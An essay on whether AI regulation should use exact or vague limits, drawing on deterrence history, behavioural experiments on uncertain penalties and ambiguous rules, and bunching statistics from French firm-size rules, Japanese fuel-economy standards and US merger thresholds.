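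Altman tested this on declassified documents from the Berlin Blockade of 1948–49 and the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and on data covering every territorial seizure of this kind since 1918. In Berlin, the Soviet Union cut the land routes to the western sectors without attacking the troops there. The Western powers supplied the city by air, leaving the Soviet Union to decide whether to shoot down the aircraft. In *Advancing without Attacking*, Altman (2018) finds that this pattern of working around red lines explains the course of the Berlin crisis better than a contest to show resolve.

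Data on territory support the same conclusion. According to *Salami Tactics*, Altman found that since the First World War, states have been about nine times more likely to gain territory by fait accompli than by coercive threat. Two-thirds of the seizures targeted a grey area, either an island between two countries' main territories or a place where the border was ambiguous. That is a large share, because few of the world's borders are unclear in either way. Altman concludes that grey areas make a seizure more likely to succeed without war, and therefore more likely to happen.

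This is evidence against vague limits, at least where the defender would rather not fight. But a precise line isn't necessarily safe, because it can cover one method exactly and omit another. For example, a ban on firing at a city's garrison doesn't cover closing the city's roads. Compute limits that cover only training have the same fault.

Nuclear proliferation is a closer parallel to AI, because strong states try to stop weaker ones from acquiring a technology. Altman and Miller (2017), in *Red lines in nuclear nonproliferation*, note that the line could be drawn at enriching uranium, building a weapon or testing one, and that a government seeking the bomb can exploit weaknesses in each option to advance its programme while limiting the punishment. James Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, argues that early efforts to stop an Iranian bomb focused too much on where to set the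 line. He thinks arms control debates have long favoured tangible indicators and neglected the other side's goals, which determine how much an apparent loophole matters. A laboratory that trains models just below a limit to save money is less worrying than one that does so to build a forbidden system in parts, though an inspector may find it hard to tell them apart.

### The case for hiding the limit

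Supporters of strategic ambiguity argue that it makes people cautious at every step, because the enforcer has not promised that any step is safe. Schelling accepts that uncertainty often encourages small challenges, but adds that it "can work both ways". A state that sometimes reacts unpredictably to minor provocations may make loopholes less inviting, and an occasional booby trap placed at random may partly replace a reliable tripwire.

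The earlier example can show when this works. Suppose the challenger gains 1 from each unpunished step. It loses 10 if punished, and punishment also cancels its latest step and ends its advance. The challenger will take another step only if the chance of punishment is below one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. The enforcer can publish a limit that forbids the fourth step, or secretly choose one of the ten steps at random as the limit. The challenger may also suspect that the enforcer is bluffing and will never punish.

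| Limit | Challenger's confidence that the enforcer will punish | Steps taken |
|---|---|---|
| Public, at the fourth step | 100% | 3 |
| Public, at the fourth step | 50% | 3 |
| Secret, at a random step | 100% | 0 |
| Secret, at a random step | 80% | 2 |
| Secret, at a random step | 50% | 9 |

A secret limit works better than a public one if the challenger is nearly certain that it exists, because the first step then carries a 10 per cent risk, slightly more than the challenger will accept. If the challenger has serious doubts, the secret limit is much worse. The risk is spread over ten steps, so each seems fairly safe, and every unpunished step strengthens the suspicion of a bluff. A public limit puts all the risk at one step, where even a half-believed threat is enough to deter the challenger. With these invented numbers, the secret limit leads to fewer steps only if the challenger is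 at least 77 per cent confident that the enforcer will act.

The secret limit in this example is also exact, because the enforcer has committed to acting at a particular step. Under a vague prohibition, it would decide after seeing each step, when acting would again mean losing 5 to prevent a loss of 1. The challenger would therefore have good reason to expect leniency, and vagueness alone would do little to deter it.

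American policy on Quemoy, a small island near the Chinese mainland, was ambiguous in this discretionary way. The Nationalist government on Formosa (Taiwan) held the island, and in the 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower's administration announced that it might or might not respond to an attack there, depending on whether it considered the attack part of an assault on Formosa itself. This let the administration avoid promising to fight for a minor island without inviting China to take it. Schelling suggests that the loophole may have weakened the threat. Despite the loophole, the United States had no graceful way out of the commitment by 1958, and China kept up enough military pressure to make leaving look like retreat.

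Ambiguity also weakens the promise not to punish compliance, which a threat needs to be effective. As Schelling explains, "One more step and I shoot" deters someone only if they believe stopping will keep them safe. A government that expects an attack whatever it does has more reason to strike first. Similarly, a laboratory that thinks the enforcer may shut it down for lawful work has less reason to stay within the law and more reason to hide its work or finish quickly.

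People may misjudge an unclear limit even when the enforcer is serious about it. Schelling suggests that the Korean War may have begun as an incident that the attackers hoped was too minor to provoke the United States. He also suggests that the Soviet Union, after a long series of small moves in Cuba, apparently did not realise that American tolerance would run out. In both cases the misjudgment led to a far larger confrontation than a clear warning might have.

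### Ambiguity about weapons

The best-known formal argument for strategic ambiguity is *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström 2008), which models a small country that can refuse inspections to hide whether it has advanced weapons. A big power decides whether to attack. A peaceful big power never attacks, an aggressive one always does, and an opportunistic one attacks if it knows that the small country is unarmed. In the model, inspectors are cheap and never make mistakes.

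If inspections reveal everything, an unarmed country is exposed to attack by the opportunistic big power, so the small country always tries to arm. If it can keep its capabilities secret, the big power's doubt gives it some protection and it has less need for real weapons. Suppose a weapons programme costs 2, has a 50 per cent chance of success, and would reduce the country's losses in a war by 10 if it succeeded. Under full ambiguity, the programme's expected saving is 5 times the chance of an attack, so an ordinary government arms only if that chance exceeds 40 per cent. When weapons are expensive enough, ambiguity reduces arming so much that even the opportunist prefers it to inspections. When they are cheap, the opportunist prefers inspections, because without them it sometimes attacks an armed country or spares an unarmed one.

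The result gives little support to a vague prohibition, because the small country creates the ambiguity about its own weapons and the big power's limit plays no part. Ambiguity helps because the big power cannot promise to leave an unarmed country alone after inspecting it. Baliga and Sjöström also allow for a "crazy" government that might share weapons with terrorists, and prove that such a government always tries to acquire weapons, with or without inspections. If one dangerous AI project could do irreversible harm, reducing the number of ordinary governments that start such projects would not be enough.

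The problem of trust in inspections does carry over. A country may refuse to reveal how weak its AI programme is if it expects its rivals to take advantage. An enforcer that wants openness therefore has to convince governments that it will protect those who comply, or at least not expose them to attack.

### The Syrian red line

In August 2012 President Barack Obama warned the Syrian government that the United States would regard it as a red line if "a whole bunch of chemical weapons" started moving around or being used. He said this would change his calculus. He did not specify how much counted as "a whole bunch" or commit the United States to any particular response, although people often cite the episode as a clear line that failed.

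In June 2013 the White House said that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons on a small scale several times, and it promised more support to the opposition. On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed more than 1,400 people by the US government's estimate. Obama prepared to strike and asked Congress for approval. He then accepted a Russian-backed agreement for Syria to give up its chemical arsenal, and international inspectors oversaw the removal of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. Syrian forces used chemical weapons again in later years.

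In a 2026 talk reported by the Overseas Press Club of America, the journalist David Andelman called Obama's red line an offhand and poorly conceived remark. He thought it did more damage to the British and French leaders than to the United States, because Obama's decision not to strike left France in particular exposed. Schelling's more general point is that when a state abandons one commitment, others will doubt its remaining ones. It is harder to establish how much Syria damaged the credibility of later American threats, since nobody can observe how other governments would have behaved if Obama had attacked.

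The limit and the response were both unclear, and the president was reluctant to act, so the case can't show that exact wording would have stopped the Ghouta attack. A total ban on use would have made the small attacks unmistakable breaches, but it would also have forced the United States to act over a few deaths or back down sooner. Nigel Gould-Davies, an analyst writing about Russian threats to the West, argues that red lines are almost never fixed, because what governments will accept can change quickly. Altman and Powers (2022), in *When Redlines Fail*, point out that an adversary can ignore a red line, but they do not recommend that the United States stop drawing them.

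### Threats to sabotage AI projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies deterrence to AI through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* summarises the reasoning. A state that built superintelligence could undermine its rivals' security if it kept control of it, and everyone's if it didn't. Rivals would therefore be likely to threaten sabotage, such as a cyberattack, and the threat alone might deter a state from building it.

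The motive is believable even to people who do not expect a catastrophe. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz says in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that imminent superintelligence would threaten the power of everyone not developing it. In the numerical example, this is like a last step that does harm of 10 by itself, which a rival would accept a loss of 5 to prevent.

It is hard to know when that step has come, and critics object that the trigger for sabotage is unclear. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, describes the targets as projects that states "perceived as imminent threats to their survival". Each rival would apply this standard for itself. A government planning a large training run could not find out in advance whether another government would be frightened enough to attack it, and might conclude that secrecy was safer than restraint.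 If capabilities improved a little every month, rivals might also keep waiting for a clearer sign.

In their answer, Hendrycks and Khoja assume that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right stabilising measures could turn this impulse into workable deterrence. If they are right, governments will have some trigger for sabotage and can only choose how clear to make it. That is a reason to agree on visible limits beforehand, because stability depends on each side knowing what the other will tolerate.

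### One enforcer instead of rival states

Several of these arguments change if a single dominant enforcer replaces the rivals. Salami tactics work only when punishing a step would hurt the punisher more than the step itself. An enforcer that could cut off a laboratory's chips or electricity at a loss to itself of 0.5 would have no reason to tolerate even the first step. It might have this power against a small company, but it would probably still lose closer to 5 by punishing the United States or China, whatever its legal authority.

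A single enforcer also has more reason to care about precedent. If leniency towards one laboratory would lead five others to take the same step, the total harm is 6, which outweighs the loss of 5 from punishing. But probing also becomes easier, because every laboratory can learn from how the enforcer treated the others.

An enforcer has less need for a natural line than rival armies that cannot talk. Those armies have to settle on limits such as rivers and total bans, while an enforcer can publish a number, explain how to count it and correct misunderstandings. It still has to persuade its member governments to act together when someone exceeds the number, which they may find easier if the breach is obvious to everyone.

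Assurance is a more serious problem with a dominant enforcer than between rival states. Rivals have some reason not to punish compliant behaviour because each can retaliate, but a dominant enforcer has no such restraint. Governments deciding whether to accept its authority would want to know that they would be safe if they followed the rules, and a deliberately unclear limit gives them no such assurance. An exact limit makes it easier to assure them, but only if the enforcer cannot freely lower the limit later.

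## Laboratory experiments on exact and vague limits

In a laboratory, researchers can hold the average penalty constant and change only how much people know about it, which is nearly impossible with a real law. The economic models predict that uncertainty can make people either too cautious or not cautious enough, and experiments have produced both results. People broke rules less often when they were unsure about the punishment, but more often when they had some excuse for thinking the rule might not apply.

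### Uncertain punishments

Baker, Harel and Kugler (2004), in *The Virtues of Uncertainty in Law*, asked 44 undergraduates at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem to make 27 choices about real money. In each round, a student could keep 40 shekels (about $8), or take another 30 and risk being detected and fined. The chance of detection ranged from 5 to 60 per cent and the fine from 35 to 70 shekels. At the end, the computer picked two rounds at random, and the students tossed coins and rolled dice to find out whether they had to pay.

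In some rounds the student knew the exact chance and size of the fine, for example a 30 per cent chance of a 50-shekel fine. In others, a coin toss would decide whether the chance was 20 or 40 per cent, or whether the fine was 40 or 60 shekels. In a third kind of round, the student knew the two possible figures but not how likely each one was. The average penalty in all these examples is 15 shekels if the two figures are equally likely. The average penalty was always below the 30 shekels on offer, so a student who cared only about average winnings would have taken the risk every time.

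The table gives the percentage of choices in which students took the risk. Each figure is based on 132 choices.

| Chance of detection | Fine known | Fine decided by coin toss | Odds of each fine unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 57% | 40% | 37% |
| Decided by coin toss | 45% | 33% | 29% |
| Odds of each chance unknown | 39% | 33% | 23% |

Most of the fall came from replacing a definite figure with a coin toss. Hiding the odds as well had a smaller and only marginally significant effect. An enforcer that wanted this kind of deterrence might therefore get most of it without secrecy, by announcing that it would choose between two penalties at random.

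The size of the average penalty also mattered. When everything was certain, 84 per cent of students took the risk at an average penalty of 6 shekels and 55 per cent at 15 shekels. When both the fine and the chance of detection had unknown odds, 52 per cent took the risk at 6 shekels. In this comparison, uncertainty deterred students about as much as adding 9 shekels to the average penalty, though each percentage comes from only 44 choices.

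A game about commuting, with 125 participants in California, gave a similar result. Obeying the speed limit paid 60 cents a round, while speeding paid a dollar minus any fine. Speeders faced either a one-in-three chance of a 90-cent fine or a two-in-three chance of a 45-cent fine, so the average fine was 30 cents under both systems. About six in ten players sped when they did not know which system applied, significantly fewer than when they knew. However, when players knew the system, they had usually voted on it first, and they were much more likely to speed if their own choice had won, so the vote may explain part of the difference.

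Other evidence is less favourable to uncertainty, because the people an enforcer most needs to deter may worry about it less than others do. *Ambiguity and enforcement*, a study of hidden police monitoring, lists several findings that people dislike uncertain enforcement. But it also cites research in which young men involved in crime responded to policing much as the standard economic theory of risk predicts, and an experiment in which criminals took more risks than students or entrepreneurs.

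Uncertainty may even attract some people. Psychologists have found that people tend to avoid gambles when choosing between gains and to accept them when choosing between losses. Baker and colleagues think their students treated the extra 30 shekels as a possible gain, and so disliked not knowing how much of it they would keep. In earlier tax experiments that they review, people who still owed tax at the end of the year were more willing to claim a doubtful deduction than people who expected a refund. Similarly, an AI company with a comfortable lead may not want to gamble on how an enforcer will react, while a company that is falling behind may see obedience as a certain loss and risk punishment instead.

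In both the shekel game and the speeding game, everyone knew exactly which choice was a breach. The results therefore concern uncertain penalties and inspections, not uncertain limits.

### Unclear limits

Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema (2023), in *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms*, studied doubt about the rule itself. They recruited 1,620 American online workers and assigned about 200 to each of eight versions of a simple game. Each participant began with 20 points, worth £1, and lost a point every second until they had moved a circle past a traffic light and over a finish line. The rule in the instructions was to wait until the light turned green, and participants knew that nobody would punish them for breaking it.

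In the plain version, the light changed from red to green after 12 seconds. In the ambiguous version it turned yellow after 9 seconds, then green after 12. Moving on yellow saved a participant 3 points, or 15 pence. In the plain version 58 per cent of participants waited for green, compared with 39 per cent in the ambiguous version. About as many people moved on red in both versions, so the additional rule-breakers were people who would jump a yellow light but not a red one.

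The written rule was equally exact in both versions, so the experiment did not test vague wording directly. It does show that some people will break a rule on a weak excuse, since a yellow light is plainly not green. A phrase such as "materially advance toward superintelligence" would give them a much stronger excuse.

Compliance also fell to 39 per cent when participants first saw someone else move after 9 seconds, while the light was still red. Combining this bad example with the yellow light did not reduce compliance further, which suggests that the same people were responding to either excuse. Watching someone wait for green raised compliance only slightly, to 64 per cent.

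Molleman and colleagues also asked 1,606 other people how socially appropriate each action was, on a scale from 1 to 4. The average rating for moving after 9 seconds was 1.81 when the light was still red and 2.49 when it had turned yellow. Weaker disapproval like this could be a serious problem for a global enforcer, because its member governments might not act together against an accused who seemed to have a reasonable case.

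An unclear rule does not always lead to more violations. *Social Norms, Self-Interest and Ambiguity of Legal Norms* (Feldman and Harel, 2008) found that rules and standards had similar effects on compliance when participants had no information about social norms. The wording mattered only when they had that information, and norms of noncompliance had a much greater effect than norms of compliance. A second study found a similar relationship between ambiguity and self-interest. The yellow light experiment fits this pattern, since every second of waiting cost money.

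### Gaming and good work

Uncertainty may do more to discourage people from exploiting a law than from breaking it. Employers can sometimes avoid paying employment benefits by hiring someone as an independent contractor. This is legitimate if it suits the work, but some employers do it only for the legal advantage. Feldman and Lifshitz (2011), in *Behind the Veil of Legal Uncertainty*, asked a representative panel of Israelis what they would do if the law would certainly grant this advantage, would grant it with a stated probability, or was ambiguous. The advantage had less influence on respondents' choices when it was uncertain.

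This experiment is closer to near-threshold gaming than the others, because the employer tries to fit into a favourable legal category instead of openly breaking a rule. An AI company that splits a project to stay below a compute limit also needs to know that the law will count the pieces separately. Doubt about this makes splitting the project less attractive.

There are two reasons for caution about the result. Respondents only reported what they would do, and when asked how other people would behave, they expected uncertain advantages to have an effect. They may have described others more honestly than themselves. Uncertainty also influenced respondents with strong preferences less than those with weak or moderate ones, so it may do little to change a determined developer's plans.

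Exact instructions have a different advantage when people need help to do a task well. In *Experimental Analysis of the Effect of Standards on Compliance and Performance*, Boussalis, Feldman and Smith (2017) gave participants a document to edit. They tested all eight combinations of general or detailed instructions, with or without an appeal to good faith, and with or without monitoring. They measured compliance and the quality of the work separately. They expected detailed instructions to damage performance and trust when combined with monitoring, and to strengthen commitment when combined with good faith. They found that detailed instructions improved performance compared with vague ones.

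Safety testing resembles editing in this respect. Engineers who want to test a model properly may not know what "adequate" testing involves, and a detailed list would help them. But nobody needs guidance on how to refrain from a large training run when such runs are banned, so the editing experiment supports exact safety duties more directly than exact prohibitions.

### Why the results conflict

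The shekel game and the traffic-light game support opposite conclusions, but they differ in two important ways. The students in the shekel game were unsure about the penalty and could lose up to 70 shekels. The online workers in the traffic-light game had an excuse for thinking that the rule did not quite apply, and they faced no penalty. In Calfee and Craswell's model, an actor who faces no penalty has no reason to be cautious and is only tempted to go further. A vague ban with a severe penalty would give people both an excuse and a reason to be afraid, and neither game can show which would influence them more.

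Feldman and Smith (2013), in *Behavioral Equity*, offer a psychological explanation for such differences. Lawyers often defend vague standards on the grounds that bad people find it harder to get round a law when they cannot tell exactly what it says. Feldman and Smith point out that well-meaning people also get round the law, often without fully realising it, and that a vague law makes it easier for them to persuade themselves that they are complying. Specific rules leave less room for this self-deception, but they can also weaken people's desire to do more than the minimum.

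They propose combining specific rules, which limit self-deception, with a warning to loophole-seekers that courts will have discretion to review what they did. If only one form can be used, they favour narrower rules wherever the harm from additional evasion exceeds the benefit of better performance, as in much of tax law. A ban on irreversibly dangerous AI seems to belong in the same category, because an enforcer gains little from a laboratory's exceptional enthusiasm for obeying the ban but could lose a great deal if a laboratory sincerely misreads it.

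### A danger point that nobody can locate

People may also be uncertain about where a disaster begins. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied this problem in games modelled on climate negotiations. Groups of ten students decided how much each member would contribute to a common effort, and every member suffered a large loss if the total fell short of a threshold. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 units, while others knew only that it lay between 100 and 200.

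Most groups avoided the loss when they knew the threshold, but when they did not know it, contributions collapsed and the groups almost always failed. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

A simplified example shows why the threshold's location matters so much. Suppose ten countries can each contribute up to 20 units, each unit costs the contributor 1, and a disaster would cost every country 40. If the countries know that the threshold for preventing the disaster is 150 units in total, and nine have contributed 15 each, the tenth can save itself 40 by paying 15. Every country is in the same position, so if any one of them holds back, the disaster happens.

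Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200. An extra unit then reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. This is worth 4 to the ten countries together but only 0.4 to the country that pays 1 for it, so each country holds back. If the range is 135 to 165, a unit reduces the chance by more than three percentage points, which is worth about 1.33 to the country paying for it, so full cooperation can survive. With these numbers, the dividing line is a range 40 units wide.

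In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range and found such a dividing line. Groups often avoided the loss when the range was narrow but almost never when it was wide.

The uncertainty in these games is about a natural threshold rather than a law. No judge decides afterwards where the threshold was, and nobody punishes the member who gave least. Someone who breaks a vague law, however, bears the penalty personally and cannot rely on other people's caution to avoid it. The games are therefore weak evidence that a vague law would fail to deter individual violators.

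The experiments have more bearing on whether governments would support an enforcer at all. Nobody knows how much computing power, or which training method, would produce a catastrophically dangerous AI. A government may therefore doubt that its own restraint makes much difference, even if all governments would be safer holding back together. With an exact legal limit, governments still would not know where the danger lies, but each would know what it had promised, and the others could more easily notice if it broke that promise. Under a vague ban, they would be unsure about the promise as well as the danger.

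Agreeing on a number is not enough, however. In the 2012 experiment, groups with an uncertain threshold could still set a collective target, but there was no penalty for missing it, and members contributed too little to meet it. An exact AI limit could overcome this problem only if a country faced consequences for exceeding it.

### From students to governments and companies

The participants in these experiments played for small sums, and most decided alone. A large AI company would first consult lawyers, who could estimate some of the odds that the Jerusalem students had to guess. The company could also absorb a fine that would alarm an individual. Much of the extra caution that uncertain penalties produced might therefore disappear, though it would be more likely to persist among executives who faced prison themselves.

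The high level of voluntary obedience may not carry over to companies and governments either. In the plain version of the traffic-light game, 58 per cent of participants gave up money to follow a pointless rule that nobody enforced. *Why people follow rules* attributes most such obedience to social expectations and people's readiness to follow rules unconditionally, although incentives and concern for others also increase it. A company's staff may share these attitudes, but they would face pressure from competitors and investors that an online worker does not. A government that believed its survival was at stake would have even less reason to obey out of habit.

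The tendency to exploit an excuse is more likely to carry over to AI developers, since part of a legal team's job is to find defensible readings of unclear rules. Developers may also have more to gain. Some participants jumped a yellow light for 15 pence, while a developer might gain several months on its rivals. However, the participants were anonymous and their rule-breaking hurt nobody. Molleman and colleagues suggest that people may take less advantage of ambiguity when others are watching, and inspectors could closely watch the few companies able to train the largest models.

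The results of the threshold games depend less on the participants' psychology, because they follow from incentives that governments would also face. But governments can try to restore cooperation in ways the students couldn't, by negotiating for years, offering one another payments and threatening trade sanctions.

Even in the most uncertain version of the shekel game, students took the risk in 23 per cent of their choices. A fall from 57 to 23 per cent would be a great success for a speed limit, but much less reassuring for a ban on irreversibly dangerous AI.

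## Statistics on crowding just below legal limits

Tax returns, merger records and vehicle registers show how companies respond to legal limits that affect their profits. If companies adjust their conduct to stay on the favourable side of a limit, an unusual number of them will end up just inside it, which economists call *bunching*. Bunching is the most direct statistical evidence of gaming near a threshold, though a company can stop just short of a limit without doing anything the law was meant to prevent.

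### Measuring a bunch

Suppose a law requires a licence for any warehouse that stores 100 tonnes or more of a flammable chemical. The table gives invented numbers of warehouses of each size.

| Tonnes stored | Warehouses expected without the law | Warehouses recorded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70–79 | 130 | 130 | 0 |
| 80–89 | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| 90–99 | 110 | 165 | +55 |
| 100–109 | 100 | 55 | −45 |
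| 110–119 | 90 | 80 | −10 |
| 120–129 | 80 | 80 | 0 |

There are 55 more warehouses than expected just below the 100-tonne limit and 55 fewer just above it. The simplest explanation is that 55 warehouses would have held 100 to 119 tonnes, but their owners kept them below 100 to avoid the licence. These 55 are 29 per cent of the 190 warehouses expected in that range.

Economists cannot observe how many warehouses of each size there would be without the limit, so they estimate the numbers. They leave out the sizes near the limit, fit a smooth curve to the rest and extend it across the gap. They then adjust the curve so that its total matches the actual number of warehouses, because each extra warehouse below the limit would otherwise have been a different size. *Identifying Causal Effects under Kink Setting* (2024) explains why they can't just compare owners on either side of the limit: such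 comparisons fail when people can choose which side to be on.

The shape of the bunch depends on how the law imposes its cost. If owners paid a fee for each tonne above 100, an owner who would have stored 102 tonnes might cut back to 100, and one who would have stored 130 might cut back to 126. The records would show a bunch at 100 but no gap above it. Economists call this kind of limit a *kink* because the cost of each additional tonne changes there.

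If owners need a flat $5,000 licence to store more than 100 tonnes, the limit creates a *notch*, a sudden jump in cost at the limit. If each extra tonne earns $500, an owner has to store about 10 tonnes beyond the limit to recover that cost. Storing 103 tonnes would lose money, so few owners store amounts just above the limit. An AI compute limit with a severe fixed penalty for any breach would create a very large notch.

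The size of a bunch is only a rough guide to how strongly people respond to a limit. *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* (Blomquist, Newey and colleagues, 2017) examines this problem for income tax. In the warehouse example, 55 extra warehouses could mean that owners will give up a lot of storage to avoid a licence, or that unusually many owners would have stored slightly over 100 tonnes without the licence rule and so had to give up very little.

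### French firms with 49 employees

A French firm that reaches 50 employees must fund a works council, set up a health and safety committee and share profits with its staff, and it faces higher costs if it dismisses ten or more people at once. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied tax records for all French firms from 1995 to 2007, concentrating on about 200,000 manufacturers.

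The number of firms normally declines smoothly as firm size increases. In France it bulges between about 46 and 49 employees and drops sharply at 50. The smooth decline resumes at around 59, but at a lower level than the pattern among smaller firms would predict. The bulge and the gap are signs of a notch. The lower level among much larger firms suggests that the duties also raise the cost of each worker, by 2.3 per cent of wages according to Garicano and colleagues' estimate. By their figures, a firm that hires its fiftieth worker takes on an extra annual cost of about a fifth of one worker's wage, and this cost rises with each further worker.

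Firms also tended to stay just below the limit. About 12 per cent remained at exactly 49 employees for two years in a row, compared with 4 per cent at 47 and 2 per cent at 52. Firms just below the limit were unusually productive for their size, as would be expected if the limit kept some of them from growing.

Garicano and colleagues estimate that the duties cost France 3.4 per cent of GDP, or 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely. Very little of this comes from the bunching itself. With flexible wages, having firms of the wrong size reduced output by only 0.02 per cent of GDP, and almost all the rest of the loss was the expense of complying. When wages cannot fall freely, which is more realistic, unemployment adds to the loss. The estimates leave out wider benefits, such as savings on public healthcare if the safety committees prevent accidents.

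### Japanese cars that gained weight

Japan's fuel-economy rules set easier targets for heavier cars, and the targets changed in steps. Under the standard with a target year of 2010, the target fell from 13 kilometres per litre for a car just under 1,520 kg to 10.5 for a car at 1,520 kg. Each manufacturer's cars had to meet their targets on average, so adding a few kilograms to a car just below a step could save the manufacturer a good deal of engineering work.

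Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, counted every new model sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, in weight bands of 10 kg. From 2001 to 2008, the band starting at 1,520 kg contained about 390 models, while the smooth curve predicted about 104. At the other steps, the number of models was between 2.1 and 8.5 times the expected number. When the government introduced new steps in 2009, the bunches moved to the new positions, which is strong evidence that the rules caused them. Ito and Sallee estimate that about a tenth of models had gained weight in response, by an average of 110 kg.

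The companies obeyed an exact rule but worked against its purpose, because heavier cars burn more fuel. The government had based the targets on weight only so that they would be similarly demanding for different kinds of car. Exemptions from an AI limit could create the same incentive. If self-driving systems were exempt, as the draft treaty allows, a developer might add driving data to a general-purpose model and apply for the exemption.

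### American mergers

American law forbids mergers of any size that may substantially lessen competition, a vague standard. Since 1976, companies have also had to notify the authorities of mergers above a certain value, so that the authorities can investigate before the merger is completed. In 2001 the notification threshold rose from about $15 million to $50 million, but the standard for which mergers are illegal did not change.

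*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) compared mergers that had just become exempt from notification with larger ones that still required it. Within each group, it also compared mergers between companies in the same industry with other mergers. These comparisons were necessary because mergers of all sizes became less common after 2000.

Figures in the *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"* (Wollmann 2018) show that investigations of newly exempt mergers fell from about 160 a year to 12. The exemption led to an estimated 324 additional mergers between competitors each year, with no similar rise among larger mergers. Anticompetitive mergers below $50 million were still illegal, but the authorities no longer heard about them in advance, and the standard apparently deterred far fewer companies.

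Some of the extra mergers may have been harmless. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, objects that the official industry categories in the study are often far wider than the markets in which companies compete. Wollmann also acknowledges that the data cannot show whether the mergers did more harm than good. The evidence is more direct for kidney dialysis clinics, where Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger* reports that exempt mergers led to more concentrated local markets and worse care, while the authorities policed reported mergers effectively and cheaply.

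Wollmann did not look for a cluster of deals just below $50 million, because people like round prices. The data contained 293 deals at exactly $50 million, but only seven in a nearby $100,000-wide price band below it and nine in a band of the same width above it. The law also forbids companies from manipulating a deal's value to avoid notification, and Wollmann presumed that the penalties would be very large.

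Companies seem to have structured deals to stay below merger notification thresholds anyway. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, found about 40 per cent more deals than expected just below the thresholds. The notification threshold has risen with the economy since 2005, so it is no longer fixed at a round number. Their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2021) reports that the cluster of deals moved with the threshold each year and did not appear among hotel and real estate deals, which are always exempt. After mergers just below the threshold, competitors' share prices rose, and in retail their product prices rose too, which suggests that competition had weakened.

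### Real changes, false reports and splitting

The warehouse records would show a bunch whether the owners really stored less, wrote 99 tonnes in their logs while storing 108, or moved ten tonnes to a second building. The fire risk falls only if the owners store less, and not by much if they go from 105 tonnes to 99.

The French study gives some evidence on all three possibilities. Just below 50 employees, annual hours per worker were about 1,710, compared with an expected 1,650 or so, and investment per worker was also higher. Firms had little reason to falsify these figures, so many probably did manage with fewer people. Garicano and colleagues doubt that many firms lied about their numbers of employees, because workers have contracts and pension rights and France had about one inspector for every hundred firms with ten or more employees. However, the drop at 50 is less clear in payroll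 records than in tax returns. The two sources count employees differently, but some false reporting is still possible.

When Garicano and colleagues added up the employees of all the companies in each group, the drop at 50 employees became less pronounced, which may mean that some groups had split their operations. Firms that belonged to no larger group showed the same drop, so splitting cannot be the whole explanation.

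Researchers who count only the firms just below a limit can also miss firms that split to avoid it. If a firm of 60 workers divides into two firms of 30, there is one fewer firm above 50 but no more at 49.

The Japanese study mainly detects real changes in car weight. Ito and Sallee took the official weights as given, but a manufacturer could hardly misstate a car's weight for long, because anyone can weigh the car. Manufacturers also can't split one car into two lighter ones to meet the rules.

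Wollmann's study counts completed mergers, so it can show a change in what companies did but not whether they understated prices or split purchases. Kepler and colleagues can detect something close to misreporting. Deals just below the threshold more often included later payments tied to the business's performance, jobs for the seller's managers and better insurance for its directors. Such terms let a buyer offer a lower stated price and compensate the seller in other ways, so less of the same merger's value counts towards the threshold.

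The Federal Trade Commission, one of the two American merger authorities, later examined acquisitions by the five largest technology companies. Wollmann notes in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* (2023) that many of the unreported deals would have required notification if the test had counted debt, deferred pay and similar benefits. Neither merger study tests whether companies split deals to stay below the limit, for example by buying a rival's branches one at a time. Some laws forbid splitting directly, such as the American law against dividing cash deposits to avoid a bank report.

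A chart of declared AI training runs would have the same weakness. A developer whose total is just under 10^24 FLOP may have trained a smaller model, left some operations out of the count or divided the work between several runs. Inspectors could tell these cases apart more easily with records that the developer keeps for other reasons, such as electricity bills, chip invoices and engineers' timesheets.

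Companies can also avoid appearing in the statistics. Almost 60 per cent of the American mergers that Wollmann examined for 1994–2011 had no public price. After the threshold rose in 2001, mergers without a published price increased by nearly 50 per cent relative to the others. Wollmann worked out some of the missing prices from the total acquisition spending that listed companies must report each year, and concluded that earlier estimates had missed more than half of the business affected by exempt mergers between competitors. The Becker Friedman Institute describes related research on a rule that requires disclosure to investors for acquisitions worth more than 10 per cent of the buyer's assets. The share of mergers that are between competitors falls sharply at that point, possibly because competitors prefer deals they can keep quiet.

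### What the limits still achieve

Bunching shows that people take a limit seriously. A manufacturer would not add 110 kg to a car to satisfy a rule it expected to ignore. A lack of bunching may mean that few people want to cross the limit, or that those who want to cross it do so without fear.

The bunches are also small compared with the activity the limits still cover. Among the manufacturers in the French study, firms with 49 to 58 employees produced less than 4 per cent of output, while firms with more than 58, which were well past the limit and subject to all the duties, produced about 72 per cent.

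In Japan, an average gain of 110 kg in a tenth of car models works out to about 11 kg per model across all models, less than 1 per cent of the average weight. Average fuel economy rose from 13.5 to 14.4 kilometres per litre between 2001 and 2013, even though the average model became 19 per cent heavier. Better technology would have brought some of this improvement without any rules, and the averages are not weighted by sales, so they cannot show how much fuel the rules saved.

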